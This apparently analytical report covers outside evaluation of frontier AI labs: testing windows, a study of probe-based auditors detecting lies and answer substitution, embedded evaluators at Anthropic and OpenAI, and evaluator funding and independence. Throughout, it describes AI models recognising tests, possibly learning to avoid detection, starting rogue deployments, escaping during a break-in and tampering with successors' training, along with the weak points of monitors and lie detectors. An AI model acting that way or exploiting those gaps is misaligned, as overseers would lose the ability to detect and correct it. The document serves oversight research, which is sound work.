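Apollo ran into the same problem and stopped. Its early tests found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and wrote that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. I think this was honest, and much more useful than a report of no misalignment based on a test the model had recognised.

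According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less mostly use existing tools and public tests, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Apollo's case fits this account because it needed new tests. If a standard evaluation takes METR one to two weeks, a window of 20 business days would leave at least two weeks for anything unexpected.

Longer windows have a drawback, because labs keep changing a model until shortly before release. A tester who starts four weeks early may be testing a version that no customer will use. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI tested an early version and later checked its conclusions against the final one, where they appeared to hold. A short check like this at the end makes an early start much more useful.

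Outside testers couldn't answer some questions even with unlimited time. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught them. But METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a normal pre-release test couldn't rule this out, since outsiders would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

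Information can make up for some of the missing time. Anthropic argued in a report on Opus 4.6 that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's own assessment. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and its evidence instead of starting from nothing. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument within days, but only if the lab has shared the evidence that would reveal it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators given very little time may not be able to use the extra information.

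Most of these windows end at public release, although a lab's own staff may start using a model earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before internal use. A lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could allow exceptions in an emergency.

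The lab could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought labs would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints. The fingerprint would prevent the lab from quietly swapping in a newer version halfway through. But ten calendar days contain only six to eight weekdays, and requiring a lab to wait does not by itself give outsiders access during that time.

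### Trading access for queries and compute

Labs are reluctant to give outside testers deeper access, so it would help to know whether more data or compute could make up for it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave simulated auditors different amounts of all three and measured how well they did.

Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and estimates one fact about the audited model. The researchers train the probe on cases with known answers, then score it on new cases. They repeat this 64 times for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size.

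Then they connect the combinations that give the same score, like contour lines on a map. If one line connects deep access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor could trade access for queries on that task and do equally well. If the lines run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

In the study, the auditor starts with access only to a neural network's output. The next level adds the scores or probabilities behind that output. Further levels add the network's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. These layers sit between the input and the output, and each turns one set of numbers into another.

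| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations for each language model |
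| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of quality | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

**Fairness.** The classifiers here give yes-or-no answers, as a model that screens loan applications might. If such a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the auditor's estimates and the true gaps:

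**mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated gap − true gap|**

where N is the number of estimates. An auditor who puts the gap of 0.15 at 0.20 has an error of 0.05 on that model, and lower is better.

Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor who can see enough answers has little need to examine the model's internals.

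In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a question about one case and returns the model's answer to another. The researchers made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar case for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The measure of the auditor's success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect auditor gets 1.

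With only the yes-or-no answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries the auditor made or how large the probe was. The raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

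This is the study's clearest case for deeper access. In this set-up, an auditor who suspects that a lab is substituting answers could make a thousand times as many queries and be no better able to detect it.

**Lies.** The third task uses language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. In some, hidden instructions tell the model to deceive the user. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. The probe is given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

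Average AUROC depended on both access and the number of conversations available to the auditor:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues report a gain of about 0.17 from the extra conversations, which gives the 0.73. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer. Once the auditor had the layer nearest the output, each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had all 3,000 conversations.

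Full access raised the probe's score from 0.78 with text alone to 0.99 on Mistral's model, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 on Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also unusual in that deeper layers kept helping and more conversations could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give auditors of another model too little access.

Charnock and colleagues think that different kinds of access mostly can't replace each other, while Goyal and colleagues find that access, data and compute sometimes can. The results above support each view for some tasks. More queries can replace deeper access well when the model's outputs contain the answer, but not at all when they contain no trace of it. Lie detection falls between these two cases.

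The results also suggest a compromise in which a lab could calculate a summary of the hidden layer on its own machines and send only that to the evaluator. The probe worked from 256 numbers per reply, which the researchers produced by averaging the layer's values and compressing them, so it did not need the weights or the complete layer. Sending only the summary would reveal much less than white-box access, although an auditor worried about manipulation would still have to trust the lab to send the right numbers.

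### How far these results reach

The lie detector did much worse on kinds of lie it had not seen in training. With all the data and full access, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and claiming the opposite of an established self-description. In another set, where the models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure, the detector did no better than guessing on two of the language models, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

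More resources did not reliably help. Beyond about 560 conversations, extra training data tended to make probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse at detecting new lies, and deeper access also made detection worse for some lies. The probes had probably learned to detect a model following an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. Larger probes helped a little, adding 0.03 on average.

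An outside evaluator will usually be looking for a kind of deception that nobody has seen in that model before, so the 0.67 is a better guide to real audits than the 0.99. Tests other than probes have this problem too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings.

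A detector with a good AUROC can still leave people with a lot of replies to check. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and one reply in 100 is a lie. In 1,000 replies, it catches nine of the ten lies and raises 99 false alarms, so someone has to read 108 flagged replies, of which only about one in 12 is a lie.

This study also uses "compute" in an unusual sense, to mean the number of parameters in the probe. That number never exceeds 200,000, and an ordinary laptop can train a network of that size. Goyal and colleagues find that more compute in this sense hardly helps to detect lies. They did not vary how long the model under audit could work, so their result has no bearing on UK AISI's finding that agents complete more attacks with larger token budgets.

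The study's closest measure of what an evaluator usually pays for is the number of queries, and its queries were short. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 3,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each would cost $6. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per run, 3,000 runs of a hacking agent would cost $30,000, and someone would also have to check the transcripts. Using 30 times as much data to make up for missing access may therefore be trivial when testing a chatbot but infeasible when testing an agent.

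Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. They show why access matters in one task and not in another, but the exact gains may not carry over to a large language model. The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with a single attempt would probably do somewhat worse, but a better method than these probes might get more out of the same resources.

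Other experiments on language models have had mixed results on how much access helps. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. They also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used the model's internals were only slightly better than those that read the text. Access to training data, which Goyal and colleagues did not vary, may explain much of the difference in the first case.

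An evaluator could not draw these curves during a real audit, because measuring the value of limited access requires full access for comparison. Somebody has to draw them beforehand, on an open-weight model or inside a lab. For hacking agents, a small study might compare three levels of access and three token budgets, with 100 runs of each combination. At $10 per run, the 900 runs would cost about $9,000, plus staff time to set them up and read the results.

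## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

A tester who gets a nearly finished model for a week can't see how it behaved during training or what the lab's own staff use it for. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab, can study its records and question its researchers. Few outsiders worked this way in early 2026. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with embedded evaluators, though the two labs offered very different amounts of access.

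### METR's pilot with four developers

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. Because the question concerns a company rather than a single model, METR didn't have to wait for a launch. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

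Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on what could be made public. It then wrote a joint report that the companies could not veto.

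METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

Any participating company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public about the withdrawal. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful for understanding the industry than for checking any one developer.

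For most of this work, METR relied on models and documents that the companies chose to share. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring in March was closer to embedded evaluation, because its tester worked on Anthropic's own systems. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders got further inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, when two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. For three people, that is 18 working days, less than one employee works in a month.

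The three of them had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents were less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, which was the central question about this incident.

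Mother Jones fairly concludes that the study was not exactly complete, but more access would have solved only part of the problem. The investigators already had more records than they could read, and they lacked the time and dependable tools to read them. They also needed compute to read these records of what other models had already done, rather than to run a model under test.

### The September pledges

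The break-in also strengthened the case for having outsiders inside the labs before anything goes wrong. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI labs and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, and said evaluators would get "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) makes the technical case for placing outside evaluators inside the labs. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures,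 such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an outsider with an API can't observe. Apollo adds that models may notice when they are being tested, a problem it encountered with Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it had been preparing for a couple of months to become an embedded evaluator. But the break-in supports the conclusion, since one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

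Employees don't see everything, so neither Amodei nor Altman could mean that evaluators would. METR was more precise in October, saying that evaluators would ideally get the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would normally have. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The comparison with an employee is a workable test of "employee-level access" because a company can look up what its own alignment researchers are allowed to open.

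### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It also says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

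Anthropic is setting up three tiers for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and more freedom to publish. The third tier adds employee-level access.

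METR is in the third tier, and in mid-October it was the only evaluator there. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This sharing may be as useful as the system access, since an employee can point to a problem that an outsider would need weeks to find.

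The two news reports describe the limits on METR differently. CNA says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's network) are off limits. UA.News says Anthropic may remove the same three categories from METR's publications. Either restriction affects readers, but if METR can't see the architecture at all, its conclusions are affected too. An evaluator looking for misbehaviour may manage without the architecture, but one who wants to know how fast models will improve could miss something important.

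SecureBio is in the first tier. It had published a trial review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A narrow review makes some sense because SecureBio has specialist knowledge of one kind of danger and doesn't need all of the company's records to apply it.

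Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is the third evaluator. Anthropic said in September that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty for evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Reuters did not report Faculty's tier or name any evaluator in the middle tier, but Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which has itself been affected by an escaped agent.

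Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic can end METR's access.

### Eleven weeks on one question

From 12 August to 29 October, METR worked at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic announced the tiers two months into that work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, said the project was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment and started well before it. The project is still the best published example of what a few outsiders can learn in several weeks with deep access.

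METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to a summary of the findings on the website Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR also saw figures on training and compute, and benchmark results for unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

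METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but was very unsure.

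METR's estimate was higher than the figure of 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because it included unreleased results from newer models that outsiders had not seen. METR also had enough context to discount some of the inside information. In informal Slack polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

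Inside access also helped METR disagree with Anthropic, which gave it the private version of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges at the start, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. If it had visited for only two or three weeks, it might have published one of the views it later gave up.

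### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, which it calls assessors, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task and can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task. ITPro quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside the company.

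**Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them, or to align and control their successors. It has four claims to check:

- Training did not reward this behaviour.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out.
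- Models have not tried it during use inside the company.
- If a model reasoned about it, people would be able to tell.

Apollo will work through these in two stages. In the first, OpenAI provides selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of changes it made during training. It also gives Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, the chance to talk to some researchers, and compute for Apollo's own tests. Apollo already knows this area from helping OpenAI test its methods for preventing scheming. That should save time, but it also means Apollo will be judging training methods it has helped OpenAI examine.

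**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and in tests. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for. OpenAI says in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

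**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, examining the tests the company uses to check models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety cases, which are documents arguing that a model is safe enough to use.

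Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved in advance. It pays for compute and supplies the equipment and workspace, but does not pay Transluce.

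Six weeks is short, but OpenAI's tests are a well-chosen target for Transluce, because a fault in them could affect every decision that relied on them rather than just one model. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover more models and include information on how test results influence release decisions.

**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may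 well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge it independently.

### How the two arrangements compare

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). METR's position at Anthropic is quite different.

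| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | The four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use, apart from customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, according to the task |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo and Transluce can talk to researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
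| Internal messaging | Probably included, if the risk teams' systems include it | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Choice of questions | METR can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Compute | Free tokens in METR's separate study of research speed | OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce; METR's resources are subject to agreement |

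The rules about staff may matter most. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who shares its secrets. But Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator most needs to hear from one who thinks a manager has ignored a safety problem. That employee may not want the company to know about the conversation.

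Slack can matter for a similar reason. Messages can show what a team may have left out of its formal reports, such as a concern that somebody raised in March and nobody answered, or an alert that engineers routinely ignore. METR would have had a harder time judging Anthropic's internal polls without knowing how casually people had answered them. Slack also holds a lot of personal and commercial material unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably start by giving evaluators access to the channels its safety teams use.

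Compute is harder to compare. Transluce says that OpenAI will cover the cost but gives no amount or limit. The amount can determine how useful the access is, particularly when evaluators have many versions of a model to test. Running METR's usual time-horizon test on ten checkpoints, for example, would take about 10,000 runs and cost roughly $100,000. An evaluator with access to ten checkpoints but only enough tokens to test two has to guess which two matter. Reading existing transcripts is usually cheaper than running new tests, so access to them is especially valuable to a team with a small compute allowance.

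### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics mostly agree that OpenAI's four assessments are worth doing, but complain that Altman promised something else. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's, since they have short contracts, no Slack and a limited choice of people to talk to. He also points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its obligations under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and thezvi thinks this suggests a retreat from Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

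Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the announcement as a retreat. All three had been closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised far more. He said nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the firings was related to information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no view on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could make other employees more nervous about talking to evaluators.

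The three have a dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason to treat their account with some care. Transluce has no such dispute and depends on OpenAI's goodwill for its follow-up, yet it says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. That makes it hard to argue that the November terms fulfil the September promise.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for getting an official statement on things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

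The point about standards is partly right, since nobody has settled how many evaluators a lab should admit, for how long, or which systems they need. But there is partial guidance. METR had published its proposals a month earlier, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Altman himself chose the comparison to employees, and it doesn't take an industry standard to see that employees can normally speak to each other without asking first.

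The promise of deeper access is easier to judge, because OpenAI has named some next steps. By early 2027 it should be clear whether Transluce got its longer assessment and whether METR and OpenAI agreed on the broader study of monitoring. Stronger evidence of deeper access would be a lab granting an assessor's request for something outside the original scope. Transluce has said it will report such requests, so outsiders should learn whether they were granted.

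Narrow access also makes it easier for evaluators to prepare. METR knows exactly which training run it will study at OpenAI and what records it will get, so it may reach a firmer conclusion than a team that has to investigate an entire company. The run is also a sensible choice, since a model can learn bad behavior during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR can't follow a problem into another part of the company unless OpenAI agrees.

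### Can six people cover a lab?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unchecked. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive in the same article. He praises the openness and hopes the arrangement will become normal, which doesn't contradict Krell's doubts about capacity.

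A rough calculation supports Krell. If METR's six people only read transcripts and spent half an hour on each, they would finish 480 in a 40-hour week. At that rate, reading one transcript from each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents would take them more than a year.

Six people can find the agents' common problems by reading a sample of transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 480 has a 99% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only about 5%. The six will therefore probably miss a rare event, and a break-in like the one in July may be one.

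AI agents can read the remaining transcripts fairly cheaply. As a hypothetical example, if each transcript were a million tokens long and a million tokens cost $1, reading 30,000 transcripts would cost $30,000. But the Hugging Face investigators used agents this way and found that the results were often wrong, so people still have to check much of the output. A team of this size would probably benefit more from a few more experienced readers than from more tokens.

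Other questions take far fewer people to answer. Six evaluators could check whether the monitors cover every place where agents work, what staff do after an alert, and whether a published risk report matches the records behind it. They wouldn't have to read every transcript, but they would need access to many parts of the company, which METR has at Anthropic and no assessor appears to have at OpenAI.

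METR's earlier study of research speed took about 28 person-weeks for one main question. At that rate, six people working every week of the year could finish about eleven such studies. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months at OpenAI for four claims, or about six person-months per claim, which is close to what METR spent on its one question. By this measure, Apollo has a reasonable number of people for its task, and the gaps at OpenAI come more from questions that nobody has been asked to study.

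METR's freedom to choose its questions at Anthropic could matter more than two or three extra staff, because a team that can answer only a few questions a year has to choose them well. If METR learns of a serious incident, it can drop a less urgent study, while an assessor with a fixed scope would first have to negotiate a change.

Larger teams would also be hard to staff. METR now has staff inside Anthropic, an assessment to carry out at OpenAI and plans to repeat its study of several companies. If Google, Meta and xAI each admitted six evaluators on Anthropic's terms, they would need 18 more people with the same rare skills, and many people with those skills currently work for the labs. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as its models become more capable. Anthropic can provide more desks and laptops fairly easily, but METR would have to hire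 and train the additional evaluators.

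## Who pays outside evaluators and who controls what they publish

Outside evaluators need money to hire and train more people. The labs have plenty and say they want the work done, but an evaluator that depends on a lab's fees may hesitate to criticise that lab. Refusing the fees solves only part of the problem, because the lab still decides which evaluators get access and often has a say in what they publish.

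### Donations, fees and free tokens

METR states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, which include its capability tests and its reviews of developers' reports. It does accept tokens and access, and donors cover its other costs. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per person. This funding lets METR turn down a lab's terms without laying anyone off.

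Other evaluators have had less secure funding. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that the group was still looking for philanthropic funders who would regularly commit at least a million dollars, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Apollo had these funding problems even though it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by then.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with a fee or by covering the cost of using its models, for example with API credits. Some assessors decline. OpenAI reasonably argues for paying on the grounds that the field needs stable funding. If labs paid nobody, only evaluators with rich donors could afford to do the work.

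OpenAI also says that no payment depends on the results. This rule bars extra payment for a favourable report, but it doesn't cover whom OpenAI hires next.

The general offer doesn't show which evaluators take money. METR told CNBC that it accepted no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce is working at OpenAI without a fee, though OpenAI covers its compute. It is unclear from press reports of OpenAI's November agreements whether Apollo and Goodfire receive a fee.

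Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic justified this by saying the work was important and urgent, and added that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It was also discussing pilot projects with METR and other nonprofits, in which the nonprofits would use their own money.

Private investors also fund some outside evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. An evaluator with investors can operate without lab fees for a while, but investors eventually want revenue, and labs are obvious customers for a company that tests AI models.

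### How an evaluator becomes dependent

A lab can influence a report without threatening anyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Suppose an evaluator with a $3 million annual budget earns $2 million a year from one lab, and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report then has an expected cost of $600,000 a year, a fifth of the budget, so the evaluator's managers might start to prefer milder wording without anyone at the lab asking for it. These numbers are invented, but fear of losing a contract can have this effect even if no lab has ever punished a critic, because the evaluator only has to believe that one might.

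An unpaid evaluator can have a similar fear about access, which donations can't buy. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them.

Evaluators may also worry about the whole field's access rather than their own. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in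 after serious incidents.

The evaluators had some reason to care about being invited back. Their first set of transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the third visit, after they had pointed out the gaps. If OpenAI had been less willing to have them back, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set. Still, a reader can't tell how much blunter the report would have been if they had not been thinking about the next invitation.

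### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In September 2026 a group of evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the labs and be protected from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the letter also opposes embedded evaluators having other significant business with the labs they assess.

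Accenture has such business with Anthropic. They run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, nine months before Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. The letter's condition depends on what counts as "significant", but a joint business group is hard to dismiss as trivial.

An evaluator's other business with a lab can matter more than the evaluation fee. In another invented example, a consulting company earns $5 million a year from evaluating a lab and $100 million from other work with it. If a critical report raised the chance of losing the other work by five percentage points, the expected loss would equal the evaluation fee. Even if the evaluators never think about this, the people who decide their promotions and budgets might.

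One argument for choosing Accenture is that it is a very large company and would survive losing an evaluation contract, while a small nonprofit might not. Also, few organisations have people who can do this work, and Anthropic wanted to start quickly. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He is right, but this doesn't answer the objection to Accenture's other business.

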